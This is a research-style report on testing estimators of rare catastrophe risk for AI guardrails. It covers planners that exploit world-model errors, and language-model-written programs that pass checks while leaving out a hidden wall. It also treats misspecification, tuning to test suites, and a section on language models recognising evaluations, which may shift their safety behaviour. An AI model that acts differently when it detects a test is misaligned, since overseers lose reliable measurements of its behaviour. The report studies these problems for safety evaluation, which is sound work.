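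Aguilar Martín proves a simple bound that explains the difference. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

loss from using the wrong model ≤ chance that the planner ever consults the model where it is wrong

If the planner runs twice with the same random numbers, once with each model, the two runs can differ only if it queries the region where one model is wrong. Otherwise it gets the same answers, makes the same moves and earns the same reward both times. A random run rarely reaches the wall, but the planner simulates crossing it at every step because the larger reward appears to lie on the other side.

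If a model's predictions change smoothly enough, the 40 random runs can rule out a large error in some regions. But Aguilar Martín calculated that those regions contained only 1.9% of the planner's queries.

The damage also depends on the planner. A second planner used the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples plans and concentrates on the best. Its plans passed through the wall less often, and its losses were statistically indistinguishable from zero, although neither planner had information about the wall. A more limited search can miss real opportunities as well as ones that exist only in the model, so a model that is safe with a weak planner may fail with a stronger one.

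Changing the planner can also fix the problem after the first collision. The changed planner marks the places where the model has been wrong and rejects plans that cross them. One collision is enough for this to work in the cart world and in a similar world with a pendulum, but in a two-dimensional world it failed in 7 of 20 episodes at the hardest setting. Because the fix requires at least one collision, it can't prevent a catastrophe that happens on the first one.

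### Language models that write the world model

Aguilar Martín then had two language models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, write the program for the planner. The models received equations for the cart that omitted the wall, along with data from 40 random runs. They could revise their program until it passed the check, which required it to match every step in that data.

With the wall at 8, half of the 40 independent samples contained no contact with it, somewhat fewer than the 63% expected. In those 20 samples, every program passed but left out the wall, and sent the planner into it. When the sample did include contact, the models usually wrote the missing rule exactly. They did so in 105 of 111 attempts across the cart and the pendulum, which has a hard stop at a certain angle. Several attempts used the same random runs, so they weren't all independent. Grouping those leaves 56 samples,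 and every attempt was exact for 50 of them (95% interval 78% to 96%).

Two of the six failures were rules that worked only near the observed collisions, and the check rejected both. The other four had the correct stop for the pendulum and an invented second one on the opposite side. All four passed the original check, and three also passed a new check on 40 fresh runs. Those three matched another 100 runs perfectly, because none of those runs reached the invented stop. Only a direct comparison with the true program on a grid of states revealed their error.

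In the two-dimensional world described earlier, an object freezes if it would enter a hidden patch. The models made 156 attempts from data that included contact with a patch, and none recovered the patch's shape. Their programs often had a straight boundary instead of a circular one. In the two main settings, the check accepted only four programs, all written from samples that had missed both patches. The planner got stuck at a patch in every episode that used these programs.

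Many of the samples contained enough information for a better estimate. When Aguilar Martín told GPT-5.4 that the patches were circles and where their centres were, it found the missing radius exactly in all 20 attempts. It never succeeded when told only that the patches were circles. An ordinary least-squares fit found one patch's centre and radius to within 0.1 in 12 of the same 20 samples. When the data covered more of the patch's edge, the fit succeeded in all 20 samples, while the language model still succeeded in none.

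### Wrong rules that do no harm

Some wrong rules pass every possible check of this kind but cause no loss. For example, the true rule in the two-dimensional world might be "freeze if the next position is inside the patch", while a wrong program uses "freeze if the next position is inside the patch and the current one is outside".

The rules differ only for an object already inside the patch. Every run starts with the object outside, and an object that tries to enter freezes at its previous position, so it never gets in. The two rules therefore make the same predictions at every step of every possible run. The planner's imagined runs also start outside and freeze the object in the same way, so the planner never uses the program in a state where it is wrong. By the bound above, the loss is zero.

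This happened in a version where the patch was a band too long for the object to go around. GPT-5.4 wrote 20 programs, and 19 of them passed both the original check and an independent one without describing the band correctly. They were harmless in that world, but the proof requires every run to start outside the patch. If an operator picked up the object and put it down inside the patch, the error could matter.

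Someone testing catastrophe estimates could use the same reasoning. An error may be safe to ignore if it is in a state that neither the agent nor its plans can reach, but even a tiny error may matter on a route to high reward. Counting how often the planner queries the model in each state would help show which errors matter.

### What a bandit with rare harm would need

The two designs test different parts of the problem:

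| | Exploding bandit | Cart with a wall |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent relies on | Probabilities over 1,024 theories | A single program |
| True mechanism | Always among the theories | Missing from the program if the sample misses it |
| How common the harm is | About 17% of random pulls | With the wall at 8, 1.1% of random runs but every planned run |
| How the agent chooses | By expected reward, partly at random | By searching for the best plan |
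| What the test measures | Explosions and reward | Lost reward |

The bandit experiment tests estimates of the probability of harm, but the harm is common and the agent doesn't search for the guardrail's mistakes. The cart experiment has a rare event and a planner that exploits the model's error, but the model never outputs a probability of harm. Neither tests whether an estimator can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk while an agent searches for its mistakes.

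Raising the explosion threshold, E, would make harm rarer without making the test much harder. With E at 8.75, an arm with a mean reward of 4 would explode about once in a million pulls, and one with a mean of 3 about once in 220 million. But after 25 pulls, the agent could estimate the arm's mean to within about 0.2. Since the means are whole numbers, it would then know the risk almost exactly. To make the test harder, the builder needs to use a cause of explosions that ordinary rewards only partly reveal, such as a fault that occurs only when two hidden features are both present and that occasionally produces a warning sign.

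Counting explosions would also no longer be enough to compare guardrails, because 10,000 episodes of 25 steps, with a risk of one in a million per step, would produce an average of only 0.25 explosions. As in the earlier language-model tests, the builder can instead add up the known risk at each step until the episode ends, then average these totals over many episodes. The builder would still need enough episodes to catch a guardrail that very occasionally allows a highly dangerous action.

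A cautious guardrail would also block the agent for longer. In the earlier example, the plants in World A and World B have risks of 1.1 and 11 in a million per day. Suppose the guardrail's threshold is five in a million and the two worlds start with equal probability. The set-based guardrail then needs α just below 0.025 for 95% confidence. It will keep World B in its set, and the plant shut, until World B's posterior probability falls below 2.5%, which takes about 366,000 quiet days, or 1,000 years. In the bandit, 25 rewards can rule out many theories because each theory predicts different results from ordinary pulls.

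The builder would also need an agent that looks for the guardrail's mistakes. The agent should have many more than ten actions and some knowledge of its own about which ones earn high reward. The builder could train it for reward with the guardrail in place. Testing several agents of increasing strength would show whether the harm rises as the search improves. A tester who used only the cross-entropy planner would have approved the cart model that had no wall.

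## What a pass shows when the test world shares the estimator's assumptions

Suppose a developer claims that an estimator can estimate flood risk to within a factor of ten in any plant whose components fail independently. If a builder finds one such plant where the estimates are consistently 100 times too low, the claim is false, no matter how many other plants the estimator has handled well. This conclusion holds only if the plant meets the developer's stated assumptions, the reference value is accurate, the data can reveal the risk, and the tester scores the estimates against the right target.

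One bad estimate doesn't show that a method has failed, because even a correct method sometimes misses by chance. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that a random draw falls outside a correct 95% interval 5% of the time, and that Bayesian estimates are calibrated only on average over the prior. A fair test of a Bayesian estimator therefore needs many worlds, like the plants chosen by coin toss earlier.

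A pass supports a claim only about the plants that the builder's program makes. Suppose the program makes plants at random, and the estimator passes on all 100 that it is tested on. By the rule of three, it could still fail on up to about 3% of the plants that the program makes. Reducing this bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 plants without a failure.

A 3% failure rate could matter a great deal. If a guardrail keeps the risk at one in a million per action in 97% of plants but allows one in 1,000 in the other 3%, the average risk is 31 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the plants where the estimator fails.

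The bound also applies only to the mix of plants that the program generates. If pumps wear out in 1% of those plants, there is a 37% chance that 100 random plants will include none with worn pumps. The builder can fix this by testing 100 plants with wear and 100 without. But if the program never makes a pump wear out, even a million passes give no evidence about plants with wear.

### Verification and validation

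Engineers who write simulation software distinguish verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that those equations suit the real system.

One way to verify a program is to manufacture a solution. Suppose a program calculates the temperature T of a tank that loses heat to its surroundings and receives heat s(t) from a burner:

dT/dt = s(t) − T

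The engineer chooses the answer first, say T = sin t. Its rate of change is cos t, so the equation holds if s(t) = cos t + sin t. The engineer gives the program this heat supply and a starting temperature of zero, and checks that it returns sin t. The error should also shrink at the rate theory predicts, for example fourfold each time the engineer halves the time step. The heat supply doesn't need to match any real burner, because the engineer is only checking the program's arithmetic.

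A test world is similar, since its builder also starts from the answer. A pass can verify the estimator's learning as well as its arithmetic, but not the assumption that real plants resemble the test world. Talts and colleagues make the same distinction for simulation-based calibration, which checks an inference method under the assumed model. To check the model's assumptions, they recommend comparing its predictions with real data. For a rare catastrophe, this comparison can cover pump failures and degraded spells, but not the catastrophe itself.

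### The inverse crime

Physicists call working out a hidden cause from its measured effects an "inverse problem". An example is working out the shape of an object from the way it scatters waves. To test a method, they often simulate measurements of a known object. They commit an "inverse crime" if they use the same model to simulate the measurements and to analyse them. Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, takes the term from a textbook by Colton and Kress, who insist that the program producing the data should have "no connection" to the one analysing them.

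Suppose that, in the flooding plant example, the estimator and the builder both assume that each component's failure rate is constant. As before, 10,000 days of logs let the estimator get the one-in-a-million daily risk of a flood right to within about 17%. Now suppose a second builder, who knows nothing about the estimator, makes all three components wear out, with failure rates that rise steadily from 0.67% to 1.33% over the same period. The average rate is still 1%, so the estimator again reports about one in a million, but by the end of the log the true risk is 2.4 in a million, an error that the first builder's test could not have revealed.

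Wirgin defends the inverse crime on two grounds. The first rests on the example of a wave that bounces off a flat mirror. Moving the mirror by half a wavelength leaves the measurement unchanged, so even an analysis with the right model finds infinitely many possible positions. A second measurement at another frequency identifies the correct one. A test with a shared model can therefore reveal that the data don't determine the answer. Such a test is just as useful for catastrophes, because an estimator that can't recover the risk from data generated by its own model is unlikely to recover it from other data.

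Wirgin also shows how large an error a mismatch can cause. Suppose the true measurement is φ + 0.5φ², where φ is the quantity of interest, and the estimator leaves out the squared term. If φ is 0.4, the measurement is 0.48, and the estimator reports φ as 0.48, which is 20% too high. Wirgin concludes that anyone who wants an accurate answer should choose an estimator that matches the process behind the data. That is sensible advice for choosing an estimator, but a tester wants to know how large the error would be if the estimator's assumption were wrong, and a test with a shared model always puts that error at zero.

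*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods that image the inside of an object from electrical measurements on its surface, recommends first testing a reconstruction program on noise-free data generated with the same model the program uses. Failing this test usually means that the program has a bug. The next test should use data from an independent model. At the very least, that model should divide the object into much smaller cells than the program does, and not simply by subdividing the program's own cells.

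Changing only the numerical method may be a weak test, though. *AdjointFlow* (2026), which describes a learned method for inverse scattering, generated its training data with one numerical scheme and tested the method on data from less accurate schemes. The scattering data changed by up to 10%, but the adjoints, which are quantities calculated from those data, stayed almost the same. All the schemes also solved the same equations. New code can remove a numerical error that the test world shares with the estimator, but a shared assumption about how plants fail will remain unless the world's builder chooses the failure mechanism independently.

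Some researchers accept the inverse crime because they only want to compare methods. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) defends training and testing on images from the same artificial process because a different process might make every method worse but should not change their ranking. The ranking did hold when the researchers varied the width of the filter used to make the test images. But rankings don't always hold, as the Utopia teams' results showed, and a guardrail needs an accurate probability, which a ranking alone can't provide.

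### The closest wrong hypothesis

Bengio and colleagues proved their guardrail bounds on the assumption that the true theory is among the estimator's hypotheses. They note that if it is missing, and the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove a general result of this kind in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) give examples where such a result needs further assumptions in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*.

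The closest hypothesis in this sense may be a terrible one for estimating catastrophes. If the truth gives outcome x the probability p(x) and a hypothesis gives it q(x), the divergence is

D = Σ p(x)·ln(p(x)/q(x))

Each outcome counts toward the divergence in proportion to its true probability, so a one-in-a-million outcome hardly counts. Suppose a valve is open on 50% of days and the daily chance of a catastrophe is one in a million. One hypothesis has the correct chance of a catastrophe but has the valve open on 50.2% of days, which gives it a divergence of 8.0 × 10⁻⁶. A second is correct about the valve but puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and its divergence is smaller, at 5.9 × 10⁻⁶. If these are the estimator's only two hypotheses, enough data will make it nearly certain of the second, which understates the chance of a catastrophe a thousandfold. Each catastrophe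 is strong evidence against the second hypothesis, but catastrophes are so rare that the first hypothesis's tiny error about the valve counts for more.

The same thing happens when an estimator fits a Gaussian distribution to data with heavier tails. Suppose the pressure in a plant, measured from its usual level, follows a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The closest Gaussian has the same mean (zero) and variance (two). The table compares the two distributions.

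| Pressure | True chance of exceeding it | Chance under the closest Gaussian | Gaussian's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.7% | 24.0% | 1.3 times too high |
| 2 | 5.8% | 7.9% | 1.4 times too high |
| 3 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.2 times too low |
| 4 | 0.81% | 0.23% | 3.4 times too low |
| 6 | 1 in 515 | 1 in 91,000 | 176 times too low |
| 8 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 130 million | 86,000 times too low |

Under the Gaussian, the pressure has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 6.7. The true chance is about 1 in 780, roughly 1,300 times higher. If the builder had also used a Gaussian, the same estimator could have got the chance of exceeding that level right to within about 17% from 10,000 observations, so its performance in the builder's world would not have revealed this error.

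With 10,000 observations from the heavy-tailed plant, an engineer could easily see the problem, because about 81 would exceed 4 and the Gaussian predicts only 23. With 200 observations, the expected numbers are 1.6 and 0.5, so the Gaussian would probably look fine. A tester should therefore compare the model with the most extreme data available rather than rely on its average fit.

Some errors can't be detected from the fit. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) gives an example in which a simulator adds a fixed offset to a quantity, but the real process doesn't. The estimator can match the real data perfectly by shifting its estimate of the quantity in the opposite direction.

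For instance, suppose a vessel's daily peak pressure is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and the vessel bursts above 14.75. The chance of a burst is about one in a million per day. In the estimator's simulator, the gauge reads 1 unit too high, but the actual gauge is accurate. The estimator will fit every reading perfectly with a mean pressure of 9, and its estimate of the chance of a burst will be about 230 times too low. More readings from the same gauge won't reveal the error, but checking the gauge against another instrument would.

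Neural inference methods, which learn from many simulations to go straight from data to a posterior, may not even find the closest wrong hypothesis. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) explains that conventional sampling, given enough data, converges on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, which is wrong but has a clear meaning. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, warns that neural methods can instead behave erratically when the real data lie outside the range of the simulations. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) adds that one common type magnifies errors in low-probability tails, where a catastrophe estimate needs to be accurate.

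*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) compared a neural method with conventional sampling. The two methods gave almost identical posteriors when the simulator was right and very different ones when it was wrong. An engineer can therefore run both and treat disagreement as a warning that the simulator may be wrong. Agreement is less informative, since both methods could give the same wrong answer about the vessel with the misunderstood gauge.

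### Testing on another team's simulator

Cosmologists have done some of the most thorough tests with mismatched simulators. They train neural networks on simulated universes to infer quantities such as how much matter the universe contains and how strongly it clumps. Several teams have written simulators that model how galaxies form in different ways, so a network trained on one can be tested on another.

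*Simulation-based inference from the Lyman-alpha forest 1D power spectrum with CAMELS* (2026) describes a network that infers these quantities from how hydrogen absorbs light travelling to Earth. The researchers trained it on the IllustrisTNG simulator and tested it on another, SIMBA. The average amount of light that gets through in the early universe differs by about 5% to 15% between the two simulators, which was enough to severely bias the network's answers. When the researchers rescaled the light to remove this difference, the answers were still biased, much less precise, or both.

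A difference between simulators matters only if it affects the features that the estimator uses, so even a large visible difference may not matter. *Field-Level Comparison and Robustness Analysis of Cosmological N-body Simulations* (2025) trained a network on the output of one code and tested it on others. The network's answers were most biased for the two codes that differed most from the training code in a statistical test. But its answers were unbiased for a third code, CUBEP³M, even though that code's images and standard statistics differed clearly from the training code's.

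Simulators with different names and authors can still share code and assumptions. In *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026) point out that two of three simulators used in earlier tests descended from the same program, GADGET-3. All three tied the winds that blow gas out of galaxies to the properties of whole galaxies or their surroundings, and their builders had tuned them to match similar observations. Nagamine and colleagues therefore added a simulator that calculates the effects of exploding stars from local conditions in the gas. It runs on GADGET-4, the successor to GADGET-3, so it is still not fully independent.

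A network trained on IllustrisTNG and run unchanged on the new simulator failed to recover either the amount of matter or its clumpiness, and its stated uncertainties were too small. Most of the failures came from simulated universes with more galaxies than any in the training set. Within the range of the training set, the error for the amount of matter was only 1.5 times the error on IllustrisTNG.

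Comparing the number of galaxies with the training range would have flagged most of the failures. This is a version of the prior predictive check, in which an engineer simulates data from the estimator's full range of hypotheses and checks whether the real data fall within the range of the simulated data. A guardrail could use the same check to block actions in conditions its estimator wasn't trained on. The check won't catch a fault that leaves the ordinary data unchanged. Also, none of these cosmology tests measured the probability of a rare event.

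### Clues that real data lack

Simulated data can also make a test easier by accident. Causal discovery means working out from measurements which variables affect which. Researchers usually test its methods on random networks in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found that data from these networks often contain an unintended pattern that reveals which variables affect which.

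For example, suppose A affects B, which affects C. Each effect has a weight of 1.5, and each variable has its own noise with a variance of 1. The variances are then

- A: 1
- B: 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25
- C: 1.5² × 3.25 + 1 = 8.3

Each variable passes its variance to the next, which adds more, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order. Variance can fall along the chain when weights are smaller than 1, but in the common set-up that Reisach and colleagues studied, two-thirds of the weights are larger than 1 in magnitude. In their simulated networks, the share of causal paths leading from a lower variance to a higher one averaged above 0.94, compared with 0.5 for a random order.

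Reisach and colleagues then wrote a deliberately simple method, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and uses sparse regression to decide which earlier variables affect each later one. It did as well as two much more sophisticated methods, NOTEARS and GOLEM. When the researchers rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise did far worse. In a real data set on proteins, the share of paths with increasing variance was only 0.57, and neither sortnregress nor the sophisticated methods had a consistent advantage. The variance of a real measurement also depends on its units, so switching from metres to centimetres could change the answer.

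Rescaling doesn't remove every clue. In the example, the correlation is 0.83 between A and B and 0.94 between B and C. Correlations tend to get stronger along a simulated chain like this, and rescaling doesn't change them. Reisach and colleagues showed that a rule based on this pattern correctly guesses a chain's direction more than half the time.

The best protection is to include trivial methods in the test. *Reinforcement Learning for Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2024) ran sortnregress, which sorts variables by their variance, on its own test data. Sortnregress couldn't recover the network with the variables sorted in either direction. The paper's own method recovered it almost perfectly, so that method can't have relied on the order of the variances alone.

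Tests of catastrophe estimates need similar baselines. In the flooding plant, an estimator that multiplied all the failure rates in the log together would be exactly right, because the builder logged only the three components that matter. If the log also included an office heater that is broken on 1% of days, its estimate would be 100 times too low.

The range of true probabilities can be a clue too. If every test world has a risk between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, an estimator that ignores the data and always answers one in ten million will never be off by more than a factor of 100. A builder should report how well both baselines do, and should include some worlds where the catastrophe is impossible or quite likely.

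A network can also learn to recognize the simulator. *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models TNG, SIMBA, ASTRID, and EAGLE* (2025) found that a network's internal variables revealed whether its input came from IllustrisTNG or SIMBA, unless the training discouraged it. An estimator that did this could learn a separate rule for each builder and do well on all of them, but it might have no good rule for a real plant.

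### Tuning to the test

Even a fair suite of test worlds becomes less informative as developers use it to improve their estimators. Suppose a team tries 100 versions of an estimator on the same 20 worlds. Each version would pass in half of all worlds from the same source, and the versions' results are independent. Any one version has a 2% chance of passing in at least 15 of the 20 worlds, but there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 100 will. If the team publishes only the best version, it will probably seem to pass at least 75% of the time, but it will pass in only about ten of 20 new worlds.

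The rule of three has the same weakness. If an estimator fails on five of 100 worlds and passes all 100 after its developers fix those failures, the rule doesn't apply to those 100 passes, because the developers chose the final version for passing those worlds. To claim a failure rate below 3%, they need the estimator to pass 100 new worlds without a failure.

A builder should therefore withhold some worlds from developers and use them for only one test. Even a single reported score gives developers information, and if they revise the estimator in response, those worlds can't serve as a fresh test. A builder can make new worlds much more easily than an engineer can collect new records of real plants. The builder should also inspect how the estimator produced its answers. In the Utopia contest, Rohrbeck and colleagues asked for the teams' code, in case someone tried to achieve 50% coverage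 with 50 very narrow intervals and 50 very wide ones.

Testing an estimator on new worlds from the same program will show whether it was tuned to particular worlds, but not whether it was tuned to the program. If developers know that the program always makes components fail independently, they can pass the test in every sealed world by building that assumption into the estimator. At least some of the sealed worlds should therefore come from another builder, whose program the developers have never seen.

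### Estimators that recognize a test

An estimator built on a large language model might recognize that it is in a test world. No study cited in this report has tested this for estimates of catastrophe, but several from 2026 have tested whether language models can distinguish evaluations from ordinary use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of ordinary use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-source families.

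Models also seem to represent this distinction internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading the activations of six models could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale for each. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) studied models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. The smaller ones relied heavily on a few telltale words, while those near 12 billion reasoned more about the situation and showed signs of having memorized benchmarks. Rewording a test may therefore prevent a small model from detecting it, but not a larger one.

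Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognize a test when asked, so these results don't show that models behave differently whenever they recognize one. They treat this measure as an upper limit on how often models would notice a test unprompted, but that depends on the models answering honestly, which nobody has checked. They also cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by altering its internal signal of being tested, which gives some reason to think that recognition can affect behaviour.

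Recognizing a test world could change the estimates of even a completely honest estimator. Suppose one real plant in 1,000 has a hidden route to catastrophe, but builders include one in half of their test worlds. Take the two plants from the earlier example, with risks of 1.1 and 11 in a million. After a quiet log, an estimator that recognizes a test world should report about 5.9 in a million, and one that believes the plant is real should report about 1.1 in a million. The estimator could be perfectly calibrated in the test and still be badly wrong about how common hidden routes are in real plants, because the test would never use that belief.

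Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognizable a benchmark is alongside its results. A builder could measure this by mixing quiet logs from test worlds with quiet logs from real plants and testing whether the estimator, and a separate classifier, can tell them apart. The real logs need to come from similar plants, because comparing simulated logs from a chemical plant with real logs from a power station might mostly measure the difference between the two kinds of plant. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in transcripts of ordinary use, where the model that wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. Every model judged transcripts written by Claude models to be less test-like.

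## What a test cannot show about mechanisms nobody built in

Suppose an estimator has passed on worlds from several builders, and it puts the chance of a flood at a real plant at one in a million per day. The plant might still flood in a way that neither the estimator nor any builder included. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a simple formula for taking this into account. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the reasoning behind the estimate is sound, then

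P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

The estimator supplies only P(X | A), the risk if its own reasoning holds. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the plant has an omitted mechanism, and that this mechanism would cause a flood on one day in 100. The total daily risk is then

0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 11 × 10⁻⁶

The omitted mechanism contributes 10 in a million to the total probability of 11 in a million. Even if engineers made the known mechanisms a thousand times safer, and the estimator correctly reported their probability as one in a billion, the total would fall only to about 10 in a million. The same arithmetic applies to the design fault in the section on inference, but that fault was one of the estimator's hypotheses, so a builder could test for it.

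No test world can measure the 1 in 1,000 or the 1 in 100. A builder can hide mechanisms in any share of the test worlds and choose how dangerous to make them, but those choices aren't evidence about real plants. *Escape from model land* makes a similar point about people working inside simulation models, who "cannot even enunciate the possibility of a 'Big Surprise'".

### How large the omitted risk might be

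Ord and colleagues roughly estimate P(not A), the probability that an argument is flawed, from the record of past mistakes. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but the report has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

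When an estimated probability is very small, the total risk depends mostly on the chance that the estimate is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, in a talk, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an error in such an estimate is so much larger that the figure is almost useless for judging the total risk.

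Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Test worlds mostly help find errors in the calculations, which include the estimator's inference. Suppose the chance of a serious error is 2% for the calculations, 1% for the model and 0.1% for the theory. The chance of at least one error is then about 3.1%. Tests that removed every calculation error would reduce it to 1.1%, and more tests of the same kind couldn't reduce it further.

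In 1954, the American nuclear test Castle Bravo produced an explosion of 15 megatons. Its designers understood the theory but had predicted 4 to 8 megatons, because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Any test world built from the same model would have confirmed their prediction.

However, the risk can be small even when the argument for safety is flawed. When RHIC, an American particle collider, opened, its safety report relied on an upper bound of two in a billion per year for one kind of catastrophe. The reasoning was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying the Moon or the stars. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that nobody survives to observe the destruction of their own planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. When they corrected for this, they still got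 an upper bound of only one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues use the case to show that experts can miss a flaw, but it also shows that P(X | not A) can be very small. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that we have very little idea what value to give it.

A flaw may be just as likely to make an estimate too high as too low. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it could be too low by far more.

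A more serious objection is that if every action carries an extra ten-in-a-million risk from unknown mechanisms, a guardrail with a threshold of one in a million will block every action. Ord and colleagues answer a similar worry, that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. No plausible mechanism connects the two, they argue, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the risks cancel. The correction therefore matters most when an action is new and someone can describe, at least roughly, how it might go wrong.

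The real plant's record also limits the correction. If the omitted mechanism causes a flood on one day in 100, then 500 days without a flood reduce the chance that it exists from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 150,000, and the total risk falls to 1.07 in a million. A 10% chance of a mechanism that floods the plant on one day in 10,000 also adds ten in a million to the risk. But the same 500 days then reduce the total only from 10.9 to 10.5 in a million. The record is even weaker evidence about a mechanism that needs conditions the plant has never experienced.

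### A forecaster with a nearly correct equation

A model can also include every mechanism and have a slightly wrong equation. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, used an imaginary fish pond to show how much damage this can do. Let r be the fish population as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that the population a week later will be

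4r(1 − r)

The true value is

(1 − ε)·4r(1 − r) + ε·(16/5)·r(1 − 2r² + r³), with ε = 0.1

The true formula simplifies to p − 0.02·p(1 − p), where p is the forecaster's prediction for next week. A one-week forecast is therefore never wrong by more than 0.005, or half a percent of the pond's capacity.

The pond is chaotic, so small differences roughly double each week on average. If the population starts at exactly 0.3, the forecaster predicts 0.840 for the first week and the true value is 0.837. For the tenth week, the forecaster predicts 0.04 and the true value is 0.35.

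A forecaster who knows the true equation can cope with chaos by giving probabilities. Frigg and colleagues started with 1,024 possible populations, all consistent with an imprecise measurement, and applied both the true equation and the wrong one to all of them. To get probabilities, they counted how many populations ended up in each of 32 equal ranges. The wrong equation gave roughly the right probabilities after two and four weeks, but after eight weeks its probabilities hardly overlapped with the right ones. When they repeated this for 2,048 random starting measurements, the eight-week probabilities agreed in about a quarter of the cases. In almost half, they were about as far apart as in the first example.

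The forecaster then opens a casino that takes bets on the population four weeks ahead, a range at which the forecasts still look good. The odds are the reciprocals of the forecast probabilities, so a winning £1 bet on an outcome with a stated 5% chance pays £20. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each and know nothing about the true equation. In every round, each gambler bets 10% of their money on outcomes in one range of stated probability. One bets on outcomes with a stated probability above 1/2, another on those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down to those below 1/256.

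After 2,500 rounds, seven of the gamblers had at least ten times their original money and two were broke. Frigg and colleagues then ran the game from 2,048 starting points, giving the casino £1 million each time. Most of the casinos went bankrupt after a few rounds, and none lasted more than about 40.

The gamblers can win without knowing which odds are wrong because their possible gains are much larger than their losses. If the casino sets its payout as though an outcome had a one-in-1,000 chance when the true chance is one in 50, each pound bet on it returns £20 on average. If the true chance is zero, the gambler loses only the pound. An insurer who used a slightly wrong model to price cover against rare disasters could lose money in the same way.

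### Does the result generalise?

Frigg and colleagues conclude that even the slightest error in a nonlinear model's structure compromises its probabilities as a basis for decisions. They want anyone who predicts with such a model to show that it is structurally stable, which roughly means that small changes to the equation change its trajectories only a little. They admit that they have plausibility arguments but no rigorous proof that probabilities will diverge when the true system is unstable.

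Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reject this conclusion. Frigg and colleagues call the problem the "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect. Nabergall and colleagues point out that a model counts as structurally unstable if even one of its close neighbours behaves in a qualitatively different way. That neighbour may be very untypical, and the resulting errors may be tiny. The solar system is structurally unstable in this sense, yet astronomers predict it very well. The standard definition of structural stability also doesn't apply to the forecaster's equation, because the definition requires each population to have only one possible predecessor, and 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

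They also argue that two equations can make similar one-step predictions without being close. They prove that adding a small enough multiple of any bounded function to an equation like the forecaster's keeps the one-step error as small as desired. Equations with similar one-step predictions can therefore behave very differently later, and there is no reason to think that the fish example is typical. They say that small changes to a climate model's structure usually don't change its results much.

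I find this a convincing answer to the claim that nearly all nonlinear models fail in this way. It is less reassuring for someone testing an estimator, who may be able to measure only short-term accuracy. If two models can agree almost perfectly one step ahead and then diverge, accurate one-step prediction is weak evidence about the probability of a catastrophe much later.

The dispute is unresolved. *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2022) treats the original case as an argument by analogy and looks for differences between the pond and real models that might weaken the argument. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) maintain that the criticisms by Winsberg and his co-authors fail.

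The dispute may matter less for catastrophe estimates than it first seems, because testers often want to know long-run frequencies. Frigg and colleagues found that the two sets of probabilities became similar again after 16 and 32 weeks, though they warn that this won't happen in every system. In the pond, if we write r as sin²(πθ/2), the forecaster's equation spreads θ evenly between 0 and 1 in the long run, and the true equation changes that density by only about 1%. The forecaster's long-run probability that the population is below any given level, however low, is therefore within about 1% of the true probability.

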